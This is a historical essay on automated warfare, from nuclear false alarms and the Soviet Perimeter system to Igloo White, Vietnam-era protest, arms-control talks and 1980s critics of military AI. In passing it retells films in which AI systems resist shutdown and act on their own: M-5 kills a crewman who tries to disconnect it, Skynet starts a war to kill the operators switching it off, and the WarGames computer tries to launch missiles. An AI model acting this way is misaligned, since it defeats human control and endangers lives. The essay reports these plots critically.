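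The television series *Star Trek* dealt with the subject twice. In "A Taste of Armageddon" (1967), two planets have been at war for five hundred years without firing a weapon. Their computers simulate attacks and calculate who would have died, and those people report to chambers that kill them. Buildings and culture survive, so neither side has much reason to make peace. Captain Kirk destroys the computers on one planet, leaving its rulers to choose between negotiation and a real war. The computers work as intended, but they make war easier to tolerate by sparing both planets physical destruction. Tesla had hoped for the opposite, that contests between machines would gradually bring war to an end.

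"The Ultimate Computer" (1968) is about testing. A computer called M-5 takes over Kirk's ship so that human crews no longer have to risk their lives, and it performs brilliantly in its first exercise. In the next, it treats friendly ships as real enemies and kills many of the people aboard. A crewman who tries to disconnect it also dies. The first exercise would not have shown the fault, because destroying the other side was not yet the wrong response. The ending is weaker than the set-up, since Kirk simply argues the machine into shutting itself down.

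### Alarms that people caught

Real warning computers made serious errors within a few years. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. Eight minutes later, according to the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way. Exercise data had entered the live system, and the radars and satellites that should have seen the missiles had detected nothing. On 3 June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another alarm. According to The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning June 3 1980*, operators became suspicious because the number of incoming missiles on their screens went from 2 to 0 to 200. Three days later there was another false alarm, and some bomber crews started their engines, according to a White House memo, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

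A cheap component had therefore done roughly what Burdick and Wheeler imagined, although it produced a false warning instead of a false order to attack. The procedure that *Time* described kept the warning from leading to an attack, because the crews with their engines running still needed someone to tell them to go. Defense Secretary Harold Brown advised President Carter to expect more false alerts and rely on "human safeguards", according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

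Those safeguards had very little time to work. William Odom, a colonel working at the White House, once took a call reporting a submarine missile launch off Oregon, which was another false alarm. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* reports that he found it "chilling" and was left wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

In the best-known case, Soviet Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command post for a new satellite warning system on the night of 26 September 1983 when it reported one American missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the report. The satellites had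 mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket exhaust. Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His job was to report to leaders who would have had only minutes to respond.

Petrov had what Wiener said an operator needs. He knew things the computer did not take into account, such as why and how anyone would start a nuclear war, and he had just enough time. His case can't show that people are reliable in general. NORAD's staff believed their screens at first, and another officer might have passed on the warning Petrov received. Near misses are also biased evidence, because few people would be left to study a false alarm that had led to a full nuclear war.

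Despite these alarms, the Soviet Union built a system that resembles the doomsday machine in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*. It began work on Perimeter, a network of sensors and computers, a decade after the film, according to the journalist Eric Schlosser in an extract carried by The Dish's *Dr Not So Strangelove* (2014). Perimeter entered service in the mid-1980s. The leadership could switch it on during a crisis, before any attack. If the sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and contact with the high command had failed, authority to launch passed to a small group of officers in a bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the remaining missiles.

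Perimeter was less automatic than Kahn's machine, because the officers in the bunker still had to act. Its Soviet defenders argue that it made war less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will happen anyway can wait to see whether a warning is real, instead of launching within minutes for fear of losing the chance. This is a serious argument, and it reverses the usual objection, since automating the response to an attack gives leaders more time to judge a warning. The argument depends on the sensors being right. The Soviet government also kept the system secret, as in the film, so Perimeter could hardly deter American leaders, though it could still calm Soviet ones.

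Ellsberg would give the officers less credit. He argues that the United States and Russia each already have a doomsday machine, made of people, plans, training and electronics, and that either could destroy civilisation after a false alarm. A person who has trained for years to pass on an order within minutes may add little judgement. Petrov is the obvious counterexample, though he reached the right answer by rejecting his equipment's warning.

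### The president's question

*WarGames* opened in June 1983, less than four months before Petrov's alarm. At the start, missile officers receive what they believe is a real order to launch, and one of them cannot bring himself to turn his key. The order was a drill, and many other crews have failed it in the same way. Mandel (2021), in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, describes what follows. A Pentagon computer specialist proposes taking people "out of the loop" and handing the launch to a computer that plays nuclear war over and over to improve its score. A teenager connects to it by telephone, thinks he has found a game, and starts one. The officers mistake the simulated attack on their screens for a real one. After someone persuades them to wait, the computer tries to launch the missiles on its own. It stops when it learns, from repeated rounds of tic-tac-toe, that some games have no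 winner.

The opening of *WarGames* makes the film's most original point, that a drill which counts only launches will record a man's reluctance to kill millions as a malfunction to be fixed. The concern had some basis. Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, recalled in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* that they met General James Hartinger, who ran NORAD. Hartinger told them that the Defense Department was always trying to get humans out of the loop to save time, and that he slept well because he was in charge.

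President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June. Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructs what happened next from interviews and Reagan Library papers. The following Wednesday, at a meeting about arms talks, Reagan told 16 members of Congress the plot and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether something like it could really happen. A week later, Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". Studies and memos followed, and on 17 September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a directive on computer security.

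The officials who answered him took the question to be whether an outsider could break into military computers, and they already had an answer. Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned about this in 1967, to little effect. When Lasker and his co-writer wondered whether their plot was plausible, Ware told them that some officers left a connection open so that they could work from home. His warning reached the president through their film. Donald Latham, the Pentagon official who drafted the reply, also knew that the National Security Agency, the American eavesdropping service, had long been breaking into Soviet and Chinese communications.

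The White House directive *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984) set up committees, ordered agencies to protect sensitive systems and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of standards. Its published text, which omits some classified material, has no rule about who or what may order an attack. Congress later passed a law limiting the agency's role. According to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018), members had also watched clips of *WarGames* at hearings on computer crime, and the resulting law grew into the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

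The film probably sped up work that officials had already begun. The directive continued programmes from an earlier one, and the CIA's files date a version of the *National Policy* (CIA 1983) to September 1983, three months after Reagan's question. Even so, this is the best-documented case of a film in this field affecting policy, though the policy did not concern weapons. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that both superpowers put more people in the loop as a result, but he cited no order or change of procedure. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who was at the screening, said that Reagan held his views on nuclear weapons before he saw any film at Camp David. Reagan's plan for a missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, also predated the screening.

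Congress and the press treated the other half of the plot, a computer that launches missiles by itself, as too far-fetched to pursue, according to the film newsletter *AMMC #2*. NBC News told viewers that nobody could really play nuclear war with NORAD, so they could "relax and enjoy the film". Hacking had experts, recent cases and an agency eager to take charge of it, but no office in Washington was responsible for considering how much authority to give a computer.

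### Why *The Terminator* stuck

*The Terminator* came out in October 1984, a month after Reagan signed the directive, and spends very little time on its computer. A soldier from the future explains that the American military connected a defence network, Skynet, to everything and trusted it with control. Skynet came to see every human being as a threat, not only the enemy, and started a nuclear war. Its machines then hunted the survivors, and it has sent one that looks like a man back to 1984. *Terminator 2* (1991) adds that Skynet's operators had tried to switch it off, and that it fired at Russia so that the Russian counterattack would kill them.

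Colossus and M-5 had already fought off their owners' attempts to shut them down. The director, James Cameron, combined the two older fears by having a computer nobody can stop command human-looking machines that hunt people, like Dick's claws.

This combination is probably much of the reason the film became the standard picture for later stories about military robots, though nobody can prove it. The earlier machines are hard to draw. Colossus is a room full of cabinets, the computer in *WarGames* is a large box with lights, and Kubrick never shows his doomsday machine at all. The film's metal skeleton with red eyes is recognisable even when very small. The title also became a word that needs no explanation, and sequels in 2003 and 2009 kept it familiar just as armed drones were entering the news.

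The Terminator image is a poor guide to most of the problems that Wiener, Kahn and the false alarms had revealed. Wiener's machine is not hostile to anyone but wins in a way its makers did not want, and the computers of 1979 and 1980 displayed bad data. People who ask whether a real weapon is like the Terminator will conclude that it is not and may look no further, although a ship's gun can fire on the wrong aircraft without having a mind or a motive. Disarmament groups later had to decide whether the attention the image drew was worth the risk of misleading people in this way.

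## The automated battlefield in Vietnam and its first opponents, 1966–1987

In December 1967, the US Air Force began using computers to find trucks in the jungles of Laos and direct aircraft to bomb them. By the early 1970s, American pacifists and scientists were campaigning against what they called the automated battlefield, about forty years before Human Rights Watch took up the issue of killer robots.

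The system, Igloo White, came out of disappointment with ordinary bombing. Within six months of the start of the air campaign against North Vietnam in 1965, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was looking for another way to keep troops and supplies out of the South. According to Correll's *Igloo White*, the idea he seized on, a barrier, came from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor who advised the Pentagon part-time. The Jasons, a group of academic scientists who did secret work for the Pentagon, turned it into a plan in the summer of 1966.

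The Jasons proposed two barriers. One was against people, just south of the zone dividing the two Vietnams. The other was against vehicles and would consist of mines and battery-powered sensors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of roads through Laos that supplied the war in the South. The Jasons thought the military could perhaps have it in place about a year after approval, since most of the parts already existed. The military never finished the first barrier, but the second became Igloo White.

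### From a noise to an air strike

Laos was officially neutral, so the United States could not send large ground forces there to stop the trucks. Instead, aircraft dropped about 20,000 sensors. Some detected the sound of engines and others detected vibrations in the ground. An aircraft circling overhead relayed their radio signals to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom air base in Thailand, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Igloo White*. A unit there called Task Force Alpha interpreted the data and passed targets to commanders, who sent aircraft to attack.

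Suppose three sensors stand 200 metres apart beside a road and go off in turn, 40 seconds apart. Something nobody has seen is moving at 5 metres a second, a plausible speed for a loaded truck on a bad road, and the order of the signals gives its direction. If the best place to bomb is 1.5 kilometres further on, the aircraft have five minutes to get there. A longer run of signals suggests a convoy.

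The centre impressed the people who worked with it. In a memoir quoted by Gizmodo, the pilot John Halliday recalls his co-pilot telling him that the displays were a lot like the huge electronic boards in *Dr. Strangelove*.

People decided to send Igloo White's aircraft, so it was not an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's later definition, but it left them with less to decide. The historian Paul Edwards writes in *The Closed World* (1996) that the centre's computers could guide a jet to a square on the map and release its bombs while the pilot sat and watched. A person was in the loop, but approved the attack on the basis of an inference from noises.

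### Counting trucks

Edwards puts the cost of Igloo White at close to $1 billion a year. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged about 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71. But Senate staff reported in 1971 that a year's claims exceeded the number of trucks the American embassy in Laos believed to exist in all of North Vietnam, and the CIA routinely discounted such claims by three quarters. Each truck destroyed or damaged therefore cost around $50,000 by the Air Force's count, or $200,000 with the CIA's discount.

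The North Vietnamese also worked out what the sensors responded to. Edwards describes them playing tape recordings of truck engines, and leaving out bags of urine to fool devices that detected the chemical traces of people. American aircraft bombed empty jungle, and the real convoys drove through later. A tape recorder cost much less than an air strike, and an acoustic sensor alone could not confirm that a sound came from a real truck. The decoys may also have distorted the statistics on destroyed trucks, since a recording that stopped after a bombing raid could easily be mistaken for a truck that had been hit.

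The Air Force's own history, *The War against Trucks*, calls the effort ambitious and warns in its opening pages that "what seems flawless in theory" may fail in combat. Igloo White probably made the journey slower and more dangerous. But in the spring of 1972, North Vietnam still launched a major offensive in the South with tanks and heavy guns, which is hard to reconcile with the truck counts.

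### Westmoreland's forecast

On 14 October 1969, General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam until 1968 and was now the Army's chief of staff, told the Association of the United States Army what he thought the war had taught. Armies no longer gave each unit a stretch of front line to hold, he said, and the main difficulty in Vietnam had been finding the enemy. He believed the early solutions to that problem pointed to a new kind of battlefield. In the passages printed in *Gen. Westmoreland on the Army of the Future*, he predicted that data links, computer-assisted intelligence and "automated fire control" would let an army locate, track and target its enemies almost instantly. He expected to need fewer soldiers to pin the enemy down, and he thought the automated battlefield was at most ten years away.

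Westmoreland was also confident that Americans would welcome replacing soldiers with machines wherever possible. He offered no evidence, and the next day huge crowds across the country demonstrated against the war. But his view had some basis, because much of the public anger was about conscription and American deaths, and machines seemed likely to reduce both.

He did not say that a machine would decide whom to attack. "Automated fire control" can mean a computer that aims a gun at a target an officer has picked, or one that also picks the target, and in 1969 few people had reason to ask which he meant. Gary Chapman, who campaigned on military computing in the 1980s, later used the speech to argue against weapons that pick their own targets.

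### What the opponents objected to

Quakers were the first to use Westmoreland's words against him. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), a Quaker organisation, ran a research group in Philadelphia called National Action/Research on the Military-Industrial Complex (NARMIC). In January 1970 the group published a handbook, AFSC's *Weapons for Counterinsurgency* (1970), which it sold for a dollar, or 60 cents a copy for ten or more. Some of the drawings came from a North Vietnamese commission on American war crimes, which was not a neutral source.

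NARMIC then produced a slide show for local groups. Its script, quoted in AFSC's *Automated Air War*, used Westmoreland's phrase about replacing "the man with the machine", a change he had expected to win applause. NARMIC argued that the public wanted peace and the army would not fight, so the government had turned to machines to "give the appearance of peace while continuing its war". NARMIC expected voters to stop paying attention to the war as a result.

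NARMIC was partly right. American troop numbers in Vietnam fell from more than 540,000 in 1969 to about 24,000 at the end of 1972, while heavy bombing continued. But the public did not simply forget the war once the soldiers came home, since NARMIC still found audiences. *Star Trek* had raised a worry like NARMIC's in its story of two warring planets, two years before Westmoreland's speech.

In Minneapolis, campaigners targeted Honeywell, which most Americans knew for its thermostats but which also made cluster bombs. Marv Davidov, a former freedom rider in the civil rights movement who had also organised draft resistance, held the first meeting of the Honeywell Project on 8 December 1968, with 25 people present. The St. Louis Park Historical Society's *The Honeywell Project* describes a canister, which the Air Force called the "mother bomb", holding 300 to 500 smaller bombs that burst in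 the air and threw out steel balls. The campaigners argued that the weapon broke the 1907 Hague Convention's ban on unnecessary suffering. According to MinnPost (2015), they also argued that American forces used it mainly against civilians.

The campaign held teach-ins in churches and colleges, and it grew quickly. Waging Nonviolence (2025) reports that 3,000 people marched on Honeywell's annual meeting on 28 April 1970, while sympathetic shareholders inside planned to force a vote on cancelling the company's military contracts. The campaign did not win, and in 1986 a company spokesman said that 18 years of protest had had no effect on Honeywell's business decisions, as Schroeder (1986) reported in *Honeywell annual meeting takes place, Marv Davidov and other protestors speak*. The company had good reason to say this whether or not it was true. By then the protesters were asking Honeywell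 to give up nuclear weapons work, leave South Africa and convert its arms factories to peaceful production.

Distance troubled these campaigners a good deal. At a 1972 conference sponsored by the Honeywell Project, a speaker blamed the bombing on a culture that taught people to do their jobs well without thinking about the consequences. "Nobody hates Laotians," the speaker said in a recording held by MPR, *Corporate War Crimes Investigation Conference sponsored by the Honeywell Project* (1972). "They simply weren't considered." The complaint applied to the people who made and loaded the bombs as much as to those who dropped them, and it didn't depend on Igloo White's use of a computer.

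*Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a pamphlet by Berkeley scientists and engineers, attacked fellow scientists, the Jasons, for their part in the automated battlefield. It opened with an account of young French scientists chasing a famous American scientist out of the Collège de France in June 1972. *Toys Against the People (Or Remote Warfare)* (Science for the People, 1973), printed in an activist magazine a month after the pamphlet, forecast a "killing machine" at least a hundred times more efficient than the "primitive automated battlefield" of the day. The article warned that the American military would have complete control of the machine, whereas campaigners in 2012 feared that nobody would control such weapons.

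None of these groups objected mainly to machines choosing targets. They had little reason to, since people were still ordering the strikes. The opponents wanted the bombing to end, and a rule that a human must choose every target would not have stopped any B-52 raids or closed any Honeywell production lines.

### The question at Lucerne

Lawyers and officials came closer to the later argument. In September and October 1974, the Red Cross brought government experts from 48 countries to Lucerne, Switzerland, to discuss weapons that might cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. Governments had not discussed conventional weapons in these terms since the early 1930s. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, took part and described the meeting in its 1975 yearbook.

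Most of the argument was about napalm, bullets, mines and cluster bombs. In discussing cluster bombs, SIPRI distinguished "point weapons" from "area weapons", a distinction that applies equally well to sensors. With a point weapon, the attacker identifies a target and then aims at it. With an area weapon, the attacker presumes that a target is somewhere within an area and hits all of it, so any civilian there runs the same risk as a soldier. A gun can be either, depending on whether its crew knows where the target is. An air strike on a stretch of road where sensors have detected engines falls somewhere between the two, and becomes more like the use of an area weapon as the signals get older or less reliable.

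The experts also briefly discussed "future weapons", which ranged from lasers and microwaves to artificial earthquakes. These included electronic warfare, by which they meant automatically collecting target information and guiding aircraft or artillery to the target. SIPRI had reviewed the subject the year before in *World Armaments and Disarmament* (1974). Some speakers at Lucerne said that an unattended sensor would be worse than a human observer at telling military movements from civilian ones.

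In SIPRI's account, large numbers of sensors produce more information than people can analyse, so a computer has to do it. Someone could then program the computer to calculate from probabilities how best to distribute attacks, and program aircraft to hit the resulting coordinates. If civilians die, it is unclear who is responsible. This is an early form of what philosophers later called the responsibility gap, the claim that nobody could fairly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does.

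Another argument at the conference made that gap more serious. Some experts thought it pointless to call a weapon legal or illegal, and wanted the law to judge the person who used it. That works well for a soldier with a rifle, but in SIPRI's example of a bombed village, responsibility might fall on whoever placed the sensors, wrote the program, accepted its list of coordinates or flew the aircraft, and each of them could blame the others. Commanders could still be held to account for using a system they knew to be unreliable, so the gap was only partial.

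### A treaty with room for later weapons

Discussion of sensors did not get much further. The president's closing statement proposed a second conference that would concentrate on weapons that were, or might become, the subject of proposed bans or restrictions. That favoured discussion of weapons that at least one government wanted to restrict. SIPRI records a question at Lucerne about automated attacks, but no proposal to restrict them. By contrast, many non-aligned countries called for a complete ban on napalm.

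The second conference met at Lugano from 28 January to 26 February 1976. *The conference of government experts on the use of certain conventional weapons* says its task was to look further into the issues that had been so controversial at Lucerne. Meanwhile, a diplomatic conference in Geneva was updating the law of war, and in 1977 it adopted Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. According to the United Nations history of that treaty, the delegates kept to general principles and left out bans on particular weapons.

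Those went to a separate UN conference, which produced the CCW in 1980. Its three protocols covered fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, and incendiary weapons. None dealt with sensors or computers. Most of the weapons discussed raised questions about injuries or where the fire would fall, and a method of choosing targets did not fit easily into either category.

Mines were a partial exception. A mine goes off without anyone deciding to attack the person who steps on it, so it is the simplest machine that in effect selects its victim. But the experts at Lucerne discussed marking minefields and fitting each mine with a device to make it harmless after a set time. They were prepared to accept mines that exploded without a human decision at that moment, provided there were limits on place and duration.

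Doswald-Beck points out in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the structure of the CCW allowed governments to add protocols for future weapons. In 1995 they added one against lasers meant to blind people. Lasers and automated attacks had appeared on the same list at Lucerne, but talks on autonomous weapons did not begin under the CCW until 2014, forty years later.

### The Red Cross commentary

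Additional Protocol I did contain one rule for future weapons. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The ICRC explains that the answer depends on both the weapon's design and how the military expects to use it, so a weapon may be lawful for shooting down missiles, for example, but unlawful for firing at people.

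SIPRI had already seen the weakness of such reviews at the Lucerne conference, where the Swedish and American delegates said their governments were taking steps towards them. SIPRI wanted an international review instead, because a government that regards force as legitimate policy is unlikely to restrain itself much when it reviews its own weapons. Experts at the conference also described how people first said that nobody could judge a weapon's humanitarian effects before there was experience of its use, and then said that a weapon that had been used enough was conventional and therefore legal.

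The Red Cross's *Commentary on the additional protocols of 8 June to the Geneva Conventions* (Pilloud, Sandoz and colleagues, 1987) warned in its discussion of Article 36 that remotely controlled weapons, and weapons connected to sensors in the field, were leading to an automated battlefield in which the soldier mattered less and less. It also warned that people who failed to master technology would be destroyed by it. The wording is close to SIPRI's account of the Lucerne conference, which the Red Cross had convened, so a connection is likely. But the warning appeared in a reference book for lawyers and created no duty beyond Article 36 itself.

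Organised advocacy against automated warfare therefore existed before 2012. NARMIC had researchers, issued publications and took its case from place to place, and the Honeywell Project could bring out thousands of protesters. The claim that there was no such advocacy holds up better for autonomous weapons as people now define them, at least in this period. The organised activists did not ask for a rule about machines choosing targets, and the experts who raised the question of responsibility had no campaign behind them. After American bombing in Indochina ended in 1973, the activists also no longer had the war that had made the automated battlefield an urgent issue.

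## Computer scientists against weapons that think, 1983–1996

In October 1983, ten years after American bombing in Indochina ended, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced a plan to build intelligent machines for war. DARPA, which pays for the Pentagon's most speculative research, had supported much of American computer science for two decades, so some of the first people to object worked in the field that would receive the money. Unlike NARMIC and the Honeywell protesters, who had wanted to end a particular war, the computer scientists argued that nobody could write software reliable enough to trust with decisions in any war.

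### Three projects and a very fast computer

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) put the cost of the programme at about $600 million over five years. Most of the early money would go on microchips, new kinds of computer and artificial intelligence. Three military projects would show what these could do: a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a battle management system for commanders of an aircraft carrier group. Finn and DuPont (2020) write in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* that DARPA's managers included the military projects to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress. But the projects also set many of the technical targets. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* gives the example of speech recognition, where the goal was to understand 10,000 words in an office or 500 in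 a noisy place.

The programme relied heavily on expert systems, which store a specialist's knowledge as rules. One rule might be that if the slope ahead is too steep, the vehicle should look for another route. The computer keeps checking which rules apply and acts on them.

DARPA imagined a scout vehicle that could travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route from a digital map, steer around obstacles, use landmarks to correct its position, and report what it found at the other end. DARPA estimated that navigation alone would take 6,500 rules, with the computer working through 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and managed 50 to 100 a second. The vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful ordinary computers of the day could do. The whole computer had to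 fit into 15 cubic feet.

The pilot's assistant would respond to spoken commands, watch for faults and do routine jobs. If the pilot had agreed beforehand, it would do some of those jobs without asking. The battle manager would guess what the enemy intended, simulate several responses and explain which looked best. After the commander had chosen one, it would write and send the orders.

The scout reported what it saw, the pilot was still flying, and the commander still chose the plan, so none of the three was clearly an autonomous weapon. But DARPA looked forward to "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out attack missions, and it listed weapons delivery among the possible jobs for a land vehicle. It expected defence against nuclear missiles would have to rely almost completely on automated systems because there would be so little time to react. DARPA admitted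 that commanders worried about what autonomous systems would do as peace turned into war, when the rules on opening fire can change quickly.

### The argument from unreliable software

The main critics belonged to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began in 1981 at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, as a mailing list for people worried about nuclear war. One of its founders, Severo Ornstein, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air defence system. Xerox was a good place to start such a group because its researchers could avoid the pressure to apply for DARPA money. Elsewhere in the field, according to Finn and DuPont, some members lost opportunities because they opposed military work.

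The members disagreed about what kind of objection to make. Lucy Suchman, another founder, led discussions in 1982 on whether the group should say that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work. Brian Smith, the first president, strongly favoured technical arguments, and the group became known for them. One advantage of these arguments was that few people could explain why a large program fails, whereas anyone could have a moral opinion about nuclear war. Another was that people who disagreed about politics could agree about software.

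Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their assessment of Strategic Computing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, and *Computers and People* carried an assessment by them in 1985. Their case starts from the fact that a program acts on rules someone wrote in advance. The programmer sorts possible events into categories and decides what the machine should do about each, but nobody can foresee every event in a war. When something unforeseen happens, the program may treat it as a familiar event and carry out the wrong instruction instead of stopping.

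DARPA's own plan gives an example from a recent conflict in which both sides had the same computerised radar, able to follow an aircraft through its manoeuvres. One side sent in groups of four aircraft that suddenly turned off in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. People could see what was wrong, but it took several days to write new software at home and fly it out to the radars.

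DARPA concluded that the armed forces needed more adaptable computers, but the story supports CPSR's argument at least as well. A cleverer radar might cope with four aircraft fanning out, but its designers would still have anticipated only some of the tricks an enemy could try. The CPSR writers argued that artificial intelligence did not remove this limit, because such systems, like all others, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations".

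Testing can't remove it either. Testers look for the faults they can think of, and nobody can rehearse a nuclear war. Even ordinary weapons are hard to test. Suppose a robot makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 encounters. It has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through 300 trials without making one. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one in 1,000, an army would need roughly 3,000 trials with no mistakes, all under conditions very like real battles.

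Finally, faster decisions leave people less time to catch an error. Operators had only minutes to recognise the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, and missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in about five minutes. Even a person with formal authority over the final decision might be little safeguard. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that a commander would think twice if a computer announced that a missile was two minutes away and suggested which button to push.

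Ornstein, Smith and Suchman therefore opposed using these systems for decisions "in situations of potentially devastating consequence". The argument is strong for nuclear weapons, where there might be no chance to correct a serious mistake. It is weaker for a robot guarding a fence, which an army can test with blank ammunition and repair after a failure. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, so the argument depends on how the systems compare with them. The best answer is that a person may notice that a situation makes no sense, as Petrov did in 1983, while an expert system can only apply its rules.

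CPSR's most useful ally was David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria who did not share all of its objections to military work. In 1985 he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield, because he thought its goals "cannot be attained". In an essay that December, Parnas (1985) explained why none of the proposed remedies would produce software that anyone could trust. One remedy was to prove mathematically that a program meets its written specification, but such a proof can't show that the people who wrote the specification foresaw what the enemy would do.

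Jonathan Jacky took the argument to general readers. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a page collecting his early writing, he says he believes his June 1985 *Atlantic* article was the first in a popular magazine to explain the missile shield's software problem. Doubts about military software also appeared in an editorial in *Byte* magazine and on the online forum RISKS. Jacky's chapter on Strategic Computing came out in 1987 in *Computers in Battle: Will They Work?*, a book edited by David Bellin and Gary Chapman. Much of the chapter is about money. Jacky thought that DARPA, once a benevolent patron of general research, had become "militant and politicized", and he scorned computer scientists who made excuses for the programme. Many of his colleagues, however, saw the programme as a chance to pay for a generation of research.

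### Soviet numbers and missing recruits

Supporters of military robots argued that the alternatives were worse, and seldom claimed that software was perfect. *Arguments For*, part of a website on autonomous weapons that four Stanford students made in 1995–96, gives the Cold War version of this argument. The Soviet Union and its allies sometimes had two or three times as many conventional weapons as NATO. The United States had relied on the threat of a nuclear response, but that threat became less believable once the Soviet Union could reply in kind. Soviet computing was thought to be five to seven years behind, so computers looked like the cheapest way to make up the difference.

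The army also expected to run short of young men. The students report that the number of American males aged 15 to 19 fell by a fifth, from about 10.7 million in 1980 to 8.6 million, figures they took from an article by Chapman, CPSR's executive director, in the group's Fall 1987 newsletter. Fulsang (1985), in *Robots on the Battlefield*, added that a growing economy would tempt many of them into civilian jobs. He also argued that any army made up mostly of people was vulnerable to a surprise attack, especially with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that the first defenders to meet such an attack should be "a resource we can afford to lose".

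Fulsang managed combat and security projects at Odetics, a company that made robots, so he was hardly neutral. He answered the engineering objection by arguing that the theorists demanded too much, since a robot need not know the difference between a rock and a tree to go round them. His company's six-legged walking machine could climb stairs of varying sizes without any concept of a staircase. Experimental radars could already tell an American M60 tank from a Soviet T-64. A robot with a few narrow skills might therefore be useful long before anyone built a machine that understood what it saw.

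Fulsang was right that a machine can do a great deal without understanding, but telling two tanks apart is a different task from recognising that the crew of one wants to surrender. His robot was meant for attacking tanks, where recognising surrender matters less often. He expected many years to pass before an army would let a robot find and destroy an enemy with complete autonomy. He also wanted one officer to control a whole squad or platoon of robots while commanding soldiers, which would leave little time to consider each shot.

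In *Do military robots have a future in land warfare?*, a survey for the magazine *Armada International*, Geisenheyner (1989) found a flaw in the argument about recruits. He estimated that each fighting soldier already needed at least ten people in support, and the ratio was getting worse. More advanced machines would replace some fighters but require more skilled people for repairs, and armies found those people hardest to recruit.

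Chapman objected on behalf of the soldiers whom the machines were supposed to protect. He quoted General Westmoreland's confidence that Americans would applaud replacing "the man with the machine". He thought the policy left soldiers "at the mercy of the reliability of complex high technology weapons systems", with less and less control over what happened to them. This was the software argument applied to an infantryman instead of a president. The argument would be much weaker if the machines proved dependable.

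### A robot sold with or without permission to fire

The same newsletter contained a scale of autonomy by a contributor named Roth. The students summarised it in *History & Development of Autonomous Weapons*:

1. Direct operator control, where a person is in physical contact with the machine.
2. Teleoperator control, where a person works the machine from a distance, as with a drone.
3. Preprogrammed operation, where the machine follows a fixed set of orders by itself.
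4. Structured control, where sensors let it respond in simple ways to its surroundings.
5. Autonomy, which Roth's fourth level approaches. The students' own test was that a weapon should be able to find a target, decide whether to fire, and then aim, fire and reload without help.

The scale describes how much a machine can do, not who decides to attack. A naval mine belongs near the middle, although nobody approves its attack. The students' requirement to reload would also exclude Harpy, which destroys itself when it hits a radar.

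The Prowler, a sentry robot already on the market, looked like a miniature tank and carried two machine guns and a grenade launcher. Robot Defense Systems, a small Colorado company, completed a prototype in June 1984. Rogers (1984) reported in *Birth of the Killer Robots*, a *Newsweek* article, that buyers would choose its sensors, its weapons, and whether it needed permission from a person at a monitoring station before it opened fire. That last choice would determine whether the same machine was a remotely operated weapon or an autonomous one.

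The company's marketing coordinator, Walt Lee, did not expect Americans to arm the Prowler with lethal weapons, and said that if they did, a human would always be in the loop. "But there are countries where there aren't the same political or moral considerations," he added. The company had received inquiries from Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other. A royal family in the Middle East was considering a $4 million order.

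The sales argument for the Prowler was that it would save wages. The robot might cost $200,000, while keeping a highly trained military guard at one post around the clock could cost $300,000 a year. It would therefore pay for itself in eight months, not counting repairs and the wages of whoever watched the monitor. An owner who kept a person at the monitor to approve every shot would lose part of the saving, so the more autonomous setting was cheaper, whatever the company recommended.

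Others in the business were cautious. A security specialist at Bechtel, the construction firm that had proposed using the robots, thought robot sentries were inevitable but couldn't necessarily be trusted with lethal weapons. An executive at Denning Mobile Robotics, which was about to test a robot prison guard, doubted that his company would ever arm its machines. The army might get away with shooting someone in the wrong place, he said, but "you can't get away with that if you're guarding Sears". Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who received money from Denning, couldn't imagine anyone allowing "an armed thing as stupid as a robot" near people.

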